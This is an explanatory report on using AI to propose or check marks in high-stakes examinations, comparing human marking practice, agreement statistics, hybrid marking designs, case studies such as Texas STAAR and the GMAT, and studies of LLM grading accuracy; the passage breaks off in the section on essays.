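# AI Marking with Human Checking in High-Stakes Examinations

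## How are high-stakes exams marked, and what would an AI add?

A high-stakes examination is one whose result decides something important for the candidate, such as a university place or permission to practise as a doctor or solicitor. Computers have long marked the multiple-choice papers in these exams, but people still mark most written answers. For these answers, examination bodies are now testing arrangements in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system proposes a mark and a person checks it, or a person marks and the AI looks for mistakes. These arrangements should be compared with marking as people do it today, which is less exact than many candidates think.

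England's school exams are a convenient example because their regulator, Ofqual, has published a lot about how they work. Pupils take GCSEs at about 16 and A levels at about 18. According to Ofqual's delivery report for summer 2025, candidates produced more than 17 million scripts that summer (a script is one candidate's answers to one paper), and exam boards filled around 73,000 examiner contracts to mark them.

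### From answer to grade

Before candidates sit an exam, senior examiners prepare a mark scheme, which sets out what earns credit. *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper by Williamson that Ofqual published in January 2026, describes three types. An objective scheme gives the single right answer. A points-based scheme lists the elements that deserve credit, and the marker counts how many appear. A levels-based scheme describes several standards of performance, and the marker picks the level that fits best, then decides the exact mark within it. A ten-mark answer in a history exam would normally have a levels-based scheme.

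*How GCSE and A level grading works* (2025), an Ofqual guide, explains that the exam board scans each script and splits it up, so that one examiner marks many candidates' answers to the same question without knowing the candidates' names or schools. Splitting can also reduce the "halo effect", in which a marker's opinion of a candidate's earlier answers influences the mark for the next one. Dickens cites Ofqual research on this effect in *Inside the exams factory* (2025), an account for the newspaper Schools Week.

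Markers train on the mark scheme and go through standardisation, in which they practise until their marks are in line with the principal examiner's. Each marker must then mark a sample of real answers to the required standard before starting, according to Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026).

Boards continue to monitor markers while marking is under way, mainly through seeded scripts. These are answers for which senior examiners have already agreed a mark, and the board adds them to each marker's workload unannounced. *Marking consistency metrics*, a study by Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira that Ofqual published in November 2018, reports that about one answer in twenty is typically a seed. A marker whose marks differ too much from the agreed ones may get guidance or retraining, or may have to stop, and the board may go back over that person's earlier work. The method depends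 on which answers are chosen as seeds, because a board that seeded only easy ones would make its marking look more accurate than it was.

Some boards also have two examiners mark a random sample of longer answers, each without seeing the other's mark. Some then award the higher mark if the two are close, and others always use the more senior examiner's. If the marks differ by more than an agreed amount, a senior examiner usually decides the final mark, in a process called adjudication.

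After marking, the board adds up each candidate's marks and sets the grade boundaries using statistics about this year's and previous years' candidates, along with senior examiners' reading of scripts near the proposed boundaries. A candidate who doubts the result can ask for a review through their school. Under Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025), the board changes the mark if the reviewer finds an error. In summer 2025, reviewers found errors in 198,880 of the 513,045 exam components they looked at, or 38.8%, according to Tes' *How many exam grades contain marking errors?*. Schools mostly challenge results that look wrong to them, so this figure is a poor guide to the error rate in all papers.

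Professional exams are marked in a similar way. In the second part of the Solicitors Qualifying Examination (SQE), the exam for would-be solicitors in England and Wales, solicitors mark the written work after training and standardisation. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA, 2024) asks them to grade each criterion from A to F using global professional judgement rather than a checklist. The grounds for appeal are narrower than in schools. Lé's *SQE Independent Reviewer Annual Report 2025* lists three: mitigating circumstances that the candidate could not have raised earlier, a materially irregular or irrational decision, or a disputed finding of malpractice. Candidates cannot appeal simply because they disagree with a marker's judgement, so the first mark is closer to final than it is in schools.

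### Why most answers get one mark, and why a second might differ

A second examiner will probably never see the history answer unless the board picks it for a quality check or the candidate asks for a review. The main reason is cost. Ofqual's *Review of Double Marking Research* (2014) pointed out that marking everything twice would require twice as many examiners, from a pool that all the boards already share, and would double the boards' total spending on examiners' pay, one of their largest expenses.

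The benefit of a second marker also looks smaller than it once did. In a 1964 experiment with biology scripts, four teachers' marks correlated at 0.64 on average (1 would be perfect), and this rose to 0.84 when the researcher averaged the marks in pairs. But Beth Black analysed 512,224 marks that examiners had given to seeded answers in live exams and found only small improvements from a second marker. Ofqual suggests that changes to exams since the 1980s may explain the difference.

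Two competent markers can disagree without either having made a mistake. Under a levels-based scheme, an answer with a strong argument and thin evidence can get the same mark as one with a weak argument and strong evidence, and the marker has to decide how far the strength makes up for the weakness. Some researchers conclude that such an answer has no single true mark. The English system treats the most senior examiner's mark as the truest. Other disagreements are errors caused by tiredness, bias or misreading the scheme.

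The best figures for the combined effect come from Rhead and colleagues, who analysed about 16.4 million marking events from the summer 2017 exams of four boards. They estimated the probability that a candidate receives the "definitive" grade, the one that senior examiners' marks would have produced. This probability ranged from 0.96 for a mathematics qualification to 0.52 for one in English language and literature. The probability of receiving the definitive grade or an adjacent one was above 0.95 for every qualification. The figures are old, but Ofqual has published them only once, as Sherwood notes in the magazine SecEd. The method is also strict, because it allows only one right mark per answer even where others would be defensible.

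A licensing exam usually has one boundary, the pass mark, while a GCSE has several. Fewer candidates will score close enough to a boundary for the choice of marker to matter, so the share of correct results should be higher than for a graded exam in the same subject. But a wrong result in a licensing exam turns a pass into a fail or a fail into a pass, whereas a wrong GCSE result may be only one grade out.

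### Measuring agreement

Testers check a marker, human or machine, against a reference mark, which is the mark they treat as correct. Senior examiners have usually agreed this mark, but it can be wrong. Rhead and colleagues note that when most examiners give a seeded answer a different mark, the senior examiners may be wrong. Tolerance is the largest difference from the reference mark that an exam allows, and a mark outside it is a serious marking error.

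Exact agreement is the share of answers to which two markers give the identical mark. It is easy to grasp, but it treats a gap of one mark and a gap of ten alike. Weighted kappa deals with that by penalising large gaps more than small ones, and it also corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. In the most common version, which squares the gaps:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared gap between the two marks for each answer) ÷ (average squared gap if the same marks were paired at random)

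A value of 1 means identical marks, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. One human benchmark is 0.745, the agreement between two raters who marked American school essays on a six-point scale. Zhang, Badola and colleagues (2026) quote this figure from Crossley and colleagues in *Augmenting AI Scoring of Essays with GPT-Generated Responses*.

None of these measures looks directly at who passes. Take an invented exam with a single answer worth 20 marks, a pass mark of 10 and a tolerance of one mark:

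| Candidate | Reference mark | Marker's mark | Result by reference mark | Result by marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | Fail | Fail |
| B | 9 | 10 | Fail | Pass |
| C | 9 | 10 | Fail | Pass |
| D | 10 | 9 | Pass | Fail |
| E | 10 | 9 | Pass | Fail |
| F | 16 | 16 | Pass | Pass |

Four of the six candidates get the wrong result, even though the marker is never more than one mark out and so makes no serious marking errors. Both columns of marks average exactly 10. The marks match for only a third of the candidates, but weighted kappa is 1 − 0.67/18, or 0.96, which looks excellent.

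The high kappa comes largely from candidates A and F, whose marks are far apart. Without them it falls to −1, even though the marking is unchanged. Kappa therefore depends on the spread of the candidates as well as the quality of the markers. A professional body whose candidates cluster near the pass mark should not expect to match the kappa from a school or university exam.

Random marking errors affect results less in real exams than in this example, because real exams combine many answers and the errors partly cancel. An SQE2 score, for instance, is the average of 16 exercises. If a marker is too harsh or too generous on every answer, those errors do not cancel.

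### Kinds of AI marker

The simplest automated marker is a set of written rules. If the right answer is "oxygen", examiners decide in advance which misspellings to accept and whether the chemical symbol will do, and the software applies those decisions to every candidate.

A second approach is to train a model on answers that people have already marked, so that it learns patterns that predict the marks. In older systems, developers choose which features of the text the model may use, such as length or range of vocabulary. Xu's *Keeping Artificial Intelligence Human* describes one that Cambridge Assessment English built from tens of thousands of marked scripts. It assesses vocabulary partly by comparing a candidate's pairs of neighbouring words with those that learners at each level tend to use. Xu concedes that this works less well for humour, wordplay and metaphor. Newer systems use neural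 networks, which work out their own features from the marked answers. Developers can train such a network from scratch or start with a large language model (LLM), which has already learned from a vast body of general text, and fine-tune it on marked answers.

The newest approach skips that training. Examiners give a general LLM, of the sort behind ChatGPT, the mark scheme and the candidate's answer, perhaps with a few marked examples, and ask it for a mark. This is attractive because English exam boards rarely reuse or pre-test questions, so they seldom have a stock of marked answers to train on. A professional body with a few hundred candidates per sitting would probably have even fewer.

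Williamson compares these systems on two properties that matter for a high-stakes exam:

| Kind of marker | Same answer, same mark every time? | Can an expert trace how it reached the mark? |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Yes | Yes |
| Model using features that people chose | Yes | Yes |
| Neural network trained from scratch on marked answers | Yes | No |
| LLM fine-tuned on marked answers | Not necessarily | No |
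| General LLM given a mark scheme | Not necessarily | No |

An LLM's output can vary even when its input does not. Williamson cites tests in which the same input led to different outputs, even on settings meant to remove randomness. The supplier may also update a model without announcing it. An LLM will readily give reasons for a mark, but these may not reflect how it arrived at the mark, which makes the mark harder to check or defend on appeal. GPT-5 was OpenAI's latest model when Williamson wrote, so an exam body would have to test these points again on whichever model it meant to use.

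An AI's marks can also be consistent but wrong. A tired examiner's mistakes fall more or less at random across candidates, whereas a system that misreads an unusual but correct phrasing will misread it for everyone who uses it. Williamson draws on work by Paul Newton suggesting that the public forgives random error in exams more readily than systematic error.

Most answers in school exams are handwritten, so software has to transcribe them before it can mark them, and an LLM may "correct" the candidate's mistakes as it transcribes. Candidates in professional exams often type their answers, as they do in the written papers of SQE2, which avoids this problem.

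### Why exam bodies want help, and what a licence changes

The most common motive for using AI is to mark faster, at lower cost and with fewer expert hours. Difficulty recruiting examiners is part of this. Ofqual's 2014 review quoted researchers who found that boards struggled to recruit enough examiners to mark scripts once, let alone twice. It also mentioned a 2004 suggestion that software might one day supply the second mark. Professional bodies can face similar pressure. Lé expected record SQE2 numbers in 2026 and urged Kaplan, the company that runs the exam, to keep monitoring the quality of calibration sessions as assessor groups grow. The other motive is consistency, since fatigue does not affect software.

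Marking errors do more harm when an exam leads to a licence to practise. A competent candidate who is wrongly failed can lose a job or a year, and clients or patients have no way of knowing if their practitioner was wrongly passed. To account for this, the SRA's assessment board makes a first calculation of the pass mark, then considers the standard error of measurement, an estimate of how far scores vary by chance, and corrects the mark so that those above it are competent to practise. In effect, the board accepts some additional wrong fails to avoid wrong passes.

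Two recent failures in handling results after marking show what is at stake. In January 2024 a rounding error led to 175 SQE candidates being told they had failed when they had passed, Legal Futures reported. In September 2023, 1,451 doctors sat a written paper for membership of the Royal Colleges of Physicians, and 283 received the wrong result, of whom 222 had wrongly passed and 61 had wrongly failed, according to the Federation of the Royal Colleges of Physicians' *MRCP(UK) Part 2 2023/03 Diet results issue update* (2025). The doctors' union, the BMA (2025), called the error "nothing short of catastrophic". The Federation said there was no new risk to patients, because doctors at that stage work under consultants' supervision.

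In a separate explanation, *MRCP(UK) Part 2 Written Exam 2023/03 Diet*, the Federation says that staff questioned the unusually high pass rate at the time, but found nothing exceptional in the distribution of scores and let the results stand. The mistake was discovered more than a year later, when examiners preparing a new paper noticed strange statistics for some old questions.

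## In what ways can AI marks and human checks be combined?

An exam body that combines AI marks with human judgement has to decide which answers a person reads, whether that person sees the AI's mark first, and whose mark counts if the two differ. The phrase "human review" leaves all of this open. It usually suggests an examiner reading answers, but Williamson asks whether it could also cover statisticians who monitor the figures for each question.

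Two international bodies, the International Test Commission and the Association of Test Publishers (ATP), provide a starting point. Their *Guidelines for Technology Based Assessment*, which appeared in 2022 and which ATP updated in July 2025, list five approaches:

1. Software marks everything, and nobody reviews its marks.
2. Software marks everything, and people review some of its marks.
3. Software marks some answers, and the others go to people.
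4. Every answer gets one mark from software and one from a person.
5. People mark everything.

Under the 2022 edition, an exam body can choose an approach separately for each question, since software may mark some questions well and others badly. The body should also explain its choice, and compare the new approach with the old one if it switches. The list does not distinguish between examiners who can see the AI's mark and those who cannot, although seeing it affects how independent their judgement is.

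### When the AI marks first

In AI pre-marking with full checking, the AI gives every answer a provisional mark. A checker then views the answer and its mark on screen and accepts or changes the mark. The checker's decision is final. Surpass Serenity, a product for marking schools' mock exams, works this way. Teachers review every mark before pupils see it, according to the supplier's entry in *AI in Marking*, a page of award entries from the e-Assessment Association.

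This design looks like the safest way to use AI marks, because a person reads everything. But the first drawback listed for it in Williamson's table is "no efficiency gain". The others are anchoring and uncritical checking, which a later section discusses. Williamson also says a second marker should look at any answer on which the checker and the AI disagree, which adds work. However, an exam body would learn a great deal about its AI from the resulting data.

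However, one supplier, sAInaptic, claims that marking which once took an afternoon now takes 30 minutes, including human review. Its AI marks trainee swimming teachers' lesson plans for Safety Training Awards. The company makes this claim in its entry on the e-Assessment Association's page but gives no error rate there. Checking saves time only if the checker does less than mark the answer afresh, so a large saving is also a reason to ask how thorough the checking is.

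Checking a sample costs much less. The AI marks everything, people check perhaps one answer in ten, and the rest keep the AI's mark. The sample helps the exam body judge whether the AI is marking well enough, but it corrects few errors by itself. Suppose an AI marks 500 answers and gets 10 of them seriously wrong. Checkers who review a random 50 and catch every error among them will find one on average, leaving nine uncorrected. About a third of the time, they will find none. A large testing programme can draw a sample big enough to make that unlikely, but a small professional exam may not be able to.

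If the checkers find a serious marking error, the exam body has to decide what to do about the unchecked answers. Williamson suggests that if nobody can explain the error, people might have to re-mark everything. If somebody can explain it, re-marking only the affected answers might be enough, but the exam body would then have treated those candidates differently from the rest. Experts also disagree about how much evidence an exam body would need before relying on AI marks in this way.

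With routing, a rule chooses which answers people mark, for example those on which the AI's mark seems least reliable. The human mark stands for these answers and the AI's mark for the rest. In one version, from the University of North Carolina Greensboro, five AI models mark each piece of work and the majority decides, but the work goes to a person if the models disagree. Williamson says that an exam body would have to keep monitoring whether the rule picks the answers that need human marking and works equally well for different groups of candidates.

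Sampling and routing both leave the AI as the main marker. Ofqual's current rules do not allow this for the qualifications it regulates, so English exam boards could not use either design for GCSEs or A levels.

### When the AI and a person both mark

In parallel marking, the AI and a person each mark the same answer without seeing the other's mark. If the marks are close, an agreed rule turns them into a single mark. If the gap is too large, the answer goes to an adjudicator. The AI's mark cannot influence the person, which Williamson counts as an advantage. But the adjudicator must be able to weigh the likely mistakes of an AI against those of a person. The comparison also misses any error that both markers share, such as giving too much credit to a fluent but wrong answer.

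Parallel marking still needs a human marker for every answer. It can therefore save money in exams that already use two human markers per answer, but it adds a cost in exams that use only one, as most do.

Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, describe three ways to use the two marks. (The first author is David Williamson, not Ofqual's Joanna Williamson.)

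- **Quality control.** The AI's mark serves as a check on the human mark, and a large gap sends the answer to a second person.
- **Equal weighting.** The exam body averages or adds the two marks. It may again send large gaps to a second person.
- **Composite score.** A formula treats the human mark as one more feature of the answer, and combines it with the AI's mark using weights that need not be equal.

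The choice of method can decide who passes. Suppose an answer is marked out of 20 in an exam with a pass mark of 10. The examiner gives it 9 and the AI gives it 12, a gap too small for adjudication. Under quality control, the candidate keeps the 9 and fails. Averaging the two marks gives 10.5, which is a pass. A composite with four-fifths of the weight on the examiner's mark gives 9.6, which is a fail unless the exam rounds up.

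In an AI audit, people mark first, and the exam body uses an AI's separate marks to choose which answers to check again. A person then decides whether to change the mark, so the AI's mark never becomes the result.

Finally, the AI and an examiner could mark different criteria. The AI might mark grammar while the examiner marks the argument, and both marks would count. A well-phrased argument could then earn credit twice, from the AI for its language and from the examiner for its clarity. Assessors in SQE2 already grade each criterion separately, so a similar exam could use this approach without a redesigned mark scheme. But nobody would review the AI's marks unless the exam body added a separate check.

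The table below compares the designs. The drawbacks listed for parallel marking, averaging and AI audit follow from how those designs work, as do the points that sampling leaves most errors in place and that nobody checks the AI's part when the criteria are divided. The other drawbacks come from Williamson's table.

| Design | Does the person see the AI's mark first? | Whose mark stands? | Main drawbacks |
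|---|---|---|---|
| AI pre-marking, all answers checked | Usually | The checker's | Little or no time saved; anchoring |
| AI pre-marking, sample checked | Depends on the exam | The AI's, except in the sample | Most errors remain; unclear what to do when the sample reveals one |
| Routing | Depends on the exam | The person's for routed answers, the AI's for the rest | Candidates get different treatment; the rule may pick the wrong answers |
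| Parallel marking with adjudication | No | Set by an agreed rule, or the adjudicator's if the gap is large | Needs a person for every answer; misses shared errors |
| Averaged or weighted marks | No | A mixture of both | The AI's errors feed directly into results |
| Criteria divided between AI and person | Not necessarily | Each one's, for its own criteria | Double-crediting; nobody checks the AI's part |
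| AI audit | No | The human marker's, unless a second look changes it | Misses errors that the AI shares with the marker |

Exam bodies often mix these designs, as the next three examples show.

### Cambridge English

Cambridge English uses both sampling and routing for writing tests in some of its digital exams. The automarker for each exam was trained on tens of thousands of answers marked by certified examiners. *A guide to hybrid marking of Writing* (Cambridge English, 2025) introduces the process as one for the intermediate B1 and B2 exams, but also lists the more advanced C1 exam.

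The automarker marks each answer first. A second model estimates how reliable that mark is and flags answers that a person should review. Other software flags unusual answers that may indicate cheating, and people review these too. Examiners also mark a random sample of answers to monitor the automarker. A candidate's final score can come from either the automarker or an examiner.

Cambridge English promises "the same level of accuracy as fully human-marked exams", but the guide gives no error rate. It also omits the share of answers that people mark, the confidence level that triggers a review, and whether the reviewing examiner sees the automarker's score. Without these details, an outsider cannot judge how much protection the human examiners provide. A small professional body would probably have too few marked answers to train an automarker like this one.

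### The Texas state tests

Texas publishes much more. After a redesign, its school tests, known as STAAR, had six to seven times as many written questions as before, The Texas Tribune (2024) reported. The state now has software mark the answers first. Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* explains how this worked for 9.69 million answers in reading and language arts:

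1. A scoring engine marks every answer. Contractors have trained it separately for each question, on answers from earlier trials that people marked.
2. Answers that fail certain automatic rules receive zero, and the software does not send them to a person.
3. The software sends about 10% of answers to people at random. It also sends them unusual answers and those on which the engine's mark seems least likely to match an expert's.
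4. The human scorers do not see the engine's mark, and their own mark stands.
5. While the tests are still under way, the contractors retrain the engine on human marks from the random sample. The new version re-marks everything, and any further answers that it flags also go to people.

People marked 28.2% of the answers. The agency says the engine marked 72.2% alone, which would take the total over 100%, but the counts in its tables imply just under 72%. The tables also show that about 10% of all answers went to people through the random sample, 2% because they were unusual and 16% because confidence was low.

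No human check follows the second step. In third grade (about age eight or nine), 9.6% of essays scored zero because they had eight words or fewer, and another 5.4% because they mostly copied the question or the reading passage. The Texas Education Agency's public description, *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), suggested that people would mark any answer with one of the engine's warning codes, but in spring 2024 only three of the nine codes led to human marking.

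The agency checks the engine's accuracy by comparing it with human markers. It treats a question as a problem if the engine's exact agreement with the final human mark is more than 5.25 percentage points below the agreement between two people, if weighted kappa is more than 0.10 below the human figure, or if the average marks differ by more than 0.15 standard deviations. The tests for total essay scores are slightly different. The limits for kappa and averages come from Williamson and colleagues. All 24 questions passed on the random sample.

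So the engine marked roughly as people do, but the 2023 description set a stricter standard, under which the engine had to agree with people as often as they agree with each other. The 2024 report's tables also omit the remaining error rate, so a reader cannot tell how many final marks were seriously wrong or how many pupils were placed at the wrong performance level.

The savings appear to be large. The state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024, according to The Texas Tribune. Officials told the San Antonio Report that keeping full human scoring would have cost $15 million to $20 million. The net saving would be smaller, because the state still has to pay for the engine and the remaining scorers. The process has also met political opposition. A 2025 bill in the Texas Legislature proposed to ban AI from scoring written answers in state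 tests, with some exceptions.

A professional exam could easily copy the blind human marking, but the retraining would be much harder to copy because Texas had more than 30,000 randomly chosen answers for each question.

### The GMAT essay

The Graduate Management Admission Test (GMAT), which business schools use to choose students, averaged human and machine marks for its essays. Its owner, the Graduate Management Admission Council (GMAC), adopted automated essay scoring in 1999. The GMAT was the first large-scale test to do so, according to *An Evaluation of IntelliMetric Essay Scoring System* (Rudner, Garcia and Welch, 2005).

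Two people marked the early answers to each new question. Once there were enough, developers trained a model on them, and it replaced one of the two people if it performed acceptably. From then on, each essay received one human and one machine mark on a scale from 0 to 6. The final score was the average of the two marks, unless they differed by more than one point, in which case an expert reader decided the score.

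Rudner and colleagues tested the IntelliMetric software on 500 essays for each of six questions. The software and a human marker disagreed enough to need a third marker in just over 3% of cases, compared with just over 4% for two human markers. Exact agreement ranged from 54% to 62% across the questions for both pairings. The software's marks were a little generous on all six questions, although a second, larger test reduced this concern.

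The researchers also planted 78 fake essays. The software caught all those that copied the question or repeated text, but it often missed essays on the wrong topic, which its developers had not set it up to look for. GMAC did not see this as a serious problem, because the human marker would notice. An exam marked by AI alone would not have this check.

*Assessing the Reliability of GMAT Analytical Writing Assessment* (Siegert and Guo, 2009) gives later figures, from 143,859 people who took the test in 2006 and early 2007. The two marks for an essay correlated at 0.81 for one type of question and 0.83 for the other. The estimated reliability of the final score was 0.88, counting only differences between markers. Among 11,593 people who took the test twice, the two scores correlated at 0.78. These figures all measure consistency, so they do not show how many final scores were far from a reference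 mark.

They are also old, and IntelliMetric was a trained system that long predates today's LLMs. A licensing exam also needs more precision. GMAC's *How to Use the Analytical Writing Assessment score on the GMAT Exam* told business schools not to distinguish between applicants whose scores were a point or less apart. But a licensing body has to distinguish between candidates on either side of its pass mark, however close their scores are.

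The version of the GMAT with the essay ended on 31 January 2024, according to GMAC's *GMAT Focus Edition to Stand Alone in Business School Assessment*. GMAC has since introduced a separate writing test, but does not say in its description for business schools whether people or software mark it.

### Is it fair to mark candidates in different ways?

Two pupils in Texas could write identical essays and receive different scores because the software happened to select only one of the essays for human marking. Williamson sees such differences as a risk to fairness. Unless a question has an objectively right answer, a person and an AI will in practice apply slightly different criteria, even if both use the same mark scheme. Ofqual's rules require exam boards to apply their criteria consistently.

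One reply is that candidates are already treated differently because some examiners are harsher than others. I think this is only partly convincing. Examiners vary in different ways, and in exams that split up scripts, several of them mark each candidate's answers. An AI's leniency or harshness affects everyone whose answers it marks. If it is half a mark more generous than people on each answer, candidates lose half a mark, on average, each time a person marks their answer instead. Under random sampling, who loses marks is a matter of luck, but under routing the loss falls on particular kinds of candidate, such as those who phrase things unusually.

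Using the same method for everyone can also be unfair. IELTS, which runs an English test that universities and immigration authorities use, warns that an automarker may be less accurate for kinds of candidate who were rare in its training data, which leads to bias if it is the only marker. Sending those candidates' answers to human markers could make accuracy more equal, even though the methods differ. This fits the definition of fairness that Williamson and colleagues use, "comparable validity for identifiable and relevant groups".

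Whether the second reply succeeds depends on evidence from the exam in question. The Texas report usefully compares the engine's marks with human marks for different groups of pupils, but it uses the random sample, so it tests only the engine. An exam body would also need to test the final mixture of human and AI marks, including whether human markers and the AI give equally generous marks to answers of the same quality.

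An exam body can also reduce the problem by assigning each question entirely to people or entirely to the AI, so that all candidates' answers to a question are marked the same way. It could instead use parallel marking for everyone, at a higher cost, or offer a human re-mark on request, as Texas does for a fee that it waives if the score changes. Re-marks on request only help candidates who ask for them, and they would be a bigger change for an exam like the SQE, where candidates cannot appeal just because they disagree with the marking.

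Licensing exams usually have only one boundary, so the body could also have people mark every answer from any candidate whose provisional total is near the pass mark. The candidates most likely to be affected by the choice of marker would then all get the same treatment. The body would have to set a wide enough range of totals, because a large AI error could put a borderline candidate outside it.

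## How accurate are AI first marks, and what kinds of error do they leave?

The best AI systems now agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other on some kinds of answer, but fall well short on others. A model that does well on one exam can also do badly on the next. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (AlGhamdi, 2026) reports that Emirtekin's review of 49 studies from up to mid-2025 found weighted kappas ranging from 0.45 to 0.99. A claim that AI marking is accurate therefore means little unless it specifies the type of answer and the model.

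None of the studies below used answers from a licensing exam. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released newer models since the tests. These may well mark better, although several of the studies found that a newer model marked worse than an older one.

### Short factual answers

The strongest results come from short answers with a clear mark scheme. Sidali, Soret and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models for Automated Short-Answer Question Grading*, used 902 students' answers to 12 questions from liver and digestive medicine exams at Sorbonne University in Paris. Each answer could earn nothing, half a mark or one mark. Three doctors marked every answer independently, and the reference mark was the one at least two of them chose. Each model received the question, examples of correct answers, the scoring rubric and any guidelines the human markers had used. Most of the models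 marked everything twice, so the table shows ranges.

| Comparison | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| One doctor with another | 0.90–0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with the reference mark | 0.88–0.90 |
| o3 (the paper calls it GPT-4o3) with the reference mark | 0.82–0.89 |
| GPT-5 with the reference mark | 0.77–0.79 |
| Mistral Pro with the reference mark | 0.56–0.63 |
| GPT-4.5 with the reference mark | 0.54 |
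| GPT-4o with the reference mark | 0.29–0.31 |

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 performed almost as well as the doctors. The comparison slightly favours the AI, because a reference mark based on three opinions is steadier than one doctor's mark. Claude's average error was 0.06 to 0.07 marks. The smallest possible error was half a mark, so Claude must have matched the reference mark exactly on at least six in seven answers.

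Four of the five questions on which the doctors agreed least were also among those on which both Claude and o3 did worst. Some of the errors may therefore be due to the questions or the guidance rather than the AI.

Among professional exams, a medical licensing exam with short written answers would be the closest match to this study. But the study covered two specialties at one university, used a three-point scale, and tested models from July to September 2025. It also reports agreement on single answers, so we can't tell how many students would have wrongly passed or failed.

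### Mathematics and computing

*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI marking on two university computing exams. Two people had independently marked every student's work, so the researchers could compare how far the AI differed from the human markers with how far the humans differed from each other. The table's human row gives the average gap between the two people's totals, and the other rows give the average gap between the AI's total and the average of the two human totals.

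| Marker | Computer vision exam (570 students, 35 marks) | Machine learning exam (1,038 students, about 65 marks) |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 2.61 | 5.13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.86 | 3.40 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.43 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.54 | 4.37 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.69 | 4.30 |

Another Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, had the lowest error on the computer vision exam, at 1.64 marks.

These figures make the AI look somewhat better than it is, because the average of two people's marks is a steadier target than one person's. If the two people's errors are independent and similar in size, a third person of equal skill would land about 2.26 marks from their average on the first exam, not 2.61. The researchers also ran a fairer test that allowed for this, and the two Gemini models still did better than a human marker, GPT-5.5 did about as well, and Claude Opus 5 did worse. Agreement between human markers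 also varied a lot. Ten fixed pairs of people marked the first exam, and the average gap within a pair ranged from 0.85 to 3.55 marks, so an AI that matches the typical pair could be much less exact than the best pair.

The results depended heavily on the instructions. In one test, the researchers told each model to be harsh, to award the minimum defensible score and to "never give partial credit" for code that did not run. On the computer vision exam, this raised the average error of 14 of 17 open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) to at least 8 marks out of 35. Three of them gave almost everyone zero. GPT-5.5 did better, but its error still rose from 2.43 to 4.43.

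On the machine learning exam, the same instructions made ten of the 17 models worse and seven better. Most of the models had been too generous on that exam, so harsher marking offset some of their error. Instructions that an exam body tuned on last year's paper may not suit this year's.

The researchers fine-tuned five small open-weight models on about 3,900 marked examples from the two exams. This improved all five to human level or better, and harsh instructions then hardly affected them. A small professional body might not have that many marked examples.

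The AI did much worse in a smaller study of a discrete mathematics exam that required students to write proofs and show their reasoning. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (Sapkota and Murshed, 2026) tested six versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on 28 students' answers. The lowest average error in the exam total was 8 marks, and the highest correlation with the human totals was only 0.58. The paper does not compare two human markers on these scripts, so some of the gap may be ordinary disagreement between markers.

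Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) found similarly uneven accuracy in physics marking at Durham University. They tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on structured questions, essays and scientific plots, and the models' accuracy depended sharply on the type of task.

Handwriting adds another possible source of error. In April 2026 AlGhamdi, who teaches computer graphics at King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia, had Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, mark a handwritten exam in a mixture of Arabic and English. The agent ran Claude Opus 4.6. On 20 scripts, each marked out of 20, the AI's totals correlated at 0.97 with AlGhamdi's own marks but were 0.68 marks too high on average.

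Those two figures probably make the AI look better than it was. Before calculating them, AlGhamdi compared the two sets of marks, looked again at the disagreements, and changed 11 human marks and 7 AI marks. Most of these changes brought the two sets closer together. AlGhamdi changed no marks in a second sample of 15 scripts, where the AI was 1.18 marks too high and the correlation was 0.95. There was only one human marker, so we can't tell how far another lecturer's marks would have differed.

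### How a high correlation can hide wrong results

Correlation measures whether two sets of marks rise and fall together, not whether one set is higher than the other. If the AI had given every script in AlGhamdi's sample five more marks, the correlation would still have been 0.97.

Take ten invented scripts from an exam with 20 marks, a pass mark of 10 and a tolerance of one mark:

| Script | Reference mark | AI's mark | Result by reference mark | Result by AI |
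|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 6 | Fail | Fail |
| B | 7 | 8 | Fail | Fail |
| C | 8 | 8 | Fail | Fail |
| D | 9 | 10 | Fail | Pass |
| E | 9 | 11 | Fail | Pass |
| F | 10 | 11 | Pass | Pass |
| G | 11 | 12 | Pass | Pass |
| H | 12 | 13 | Pass | Pass |
| I | 14 | 15 | Pass | Pass |
| J | 15 | 16 | Pass | Pass |

The correlation is 0.99 and weighted kappa is 0.94, yet two of the five candidates who should fail have passed. Only E's mark is a serious marking error, because D's is within tolerance.

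The AI is one mark too generous on average, so the exam body could subtract a mark from every script. D would then correctly fail. E would drop to 10 and still pass. The correlation would stay at 0.99.

The number of people affected by a shift like this depends on how many are just below the pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 10 and candidates' true marks follow a bell curve with the same average and spread as the human marks in AlGhamdi's first sample. If the AI added 0.68 to every mark, about 8% of all candidates would pass when they should have failed, which would be a serious problem in a licensing exam.

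A change that reduces average error can also weaken correlation. Sapkota and Murshed tried a second set of instructions that asked for more generous partial credit. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average error in the exam total fell from 12.66 marks to 8.00, but the correlation with the human totals also fell, from 0.58 to 0.34. The generous instructions brought the AI's totals closer to the human totals but ranked students less accurately. The exact correlations are uncertain with only 28 scripts, but an exam body that chose its instructions by correlation alone would have picked the version with the larger errors.

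### Essays

Essays give the weakest results. OpRaise, a project involving the universities of Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan, collected 761 psychology essays from 125 student volunteers. Its report, *AI in University Assessment*, compares the official marks with those given by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers tried 27 versions of the instructions, kept the best for each model, and combined the three models' marks into a weighted average.

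The main test was whether the AI and the human marker put an essay in the same degree band (First, Upper Second, Lower Second, Third or Fail). The type of work differed between the universities, according to Student Voice AI's *Cambridge AI marking study finds gaps in agreement with human grades* (2026), so the table is not a fair ranking of them.

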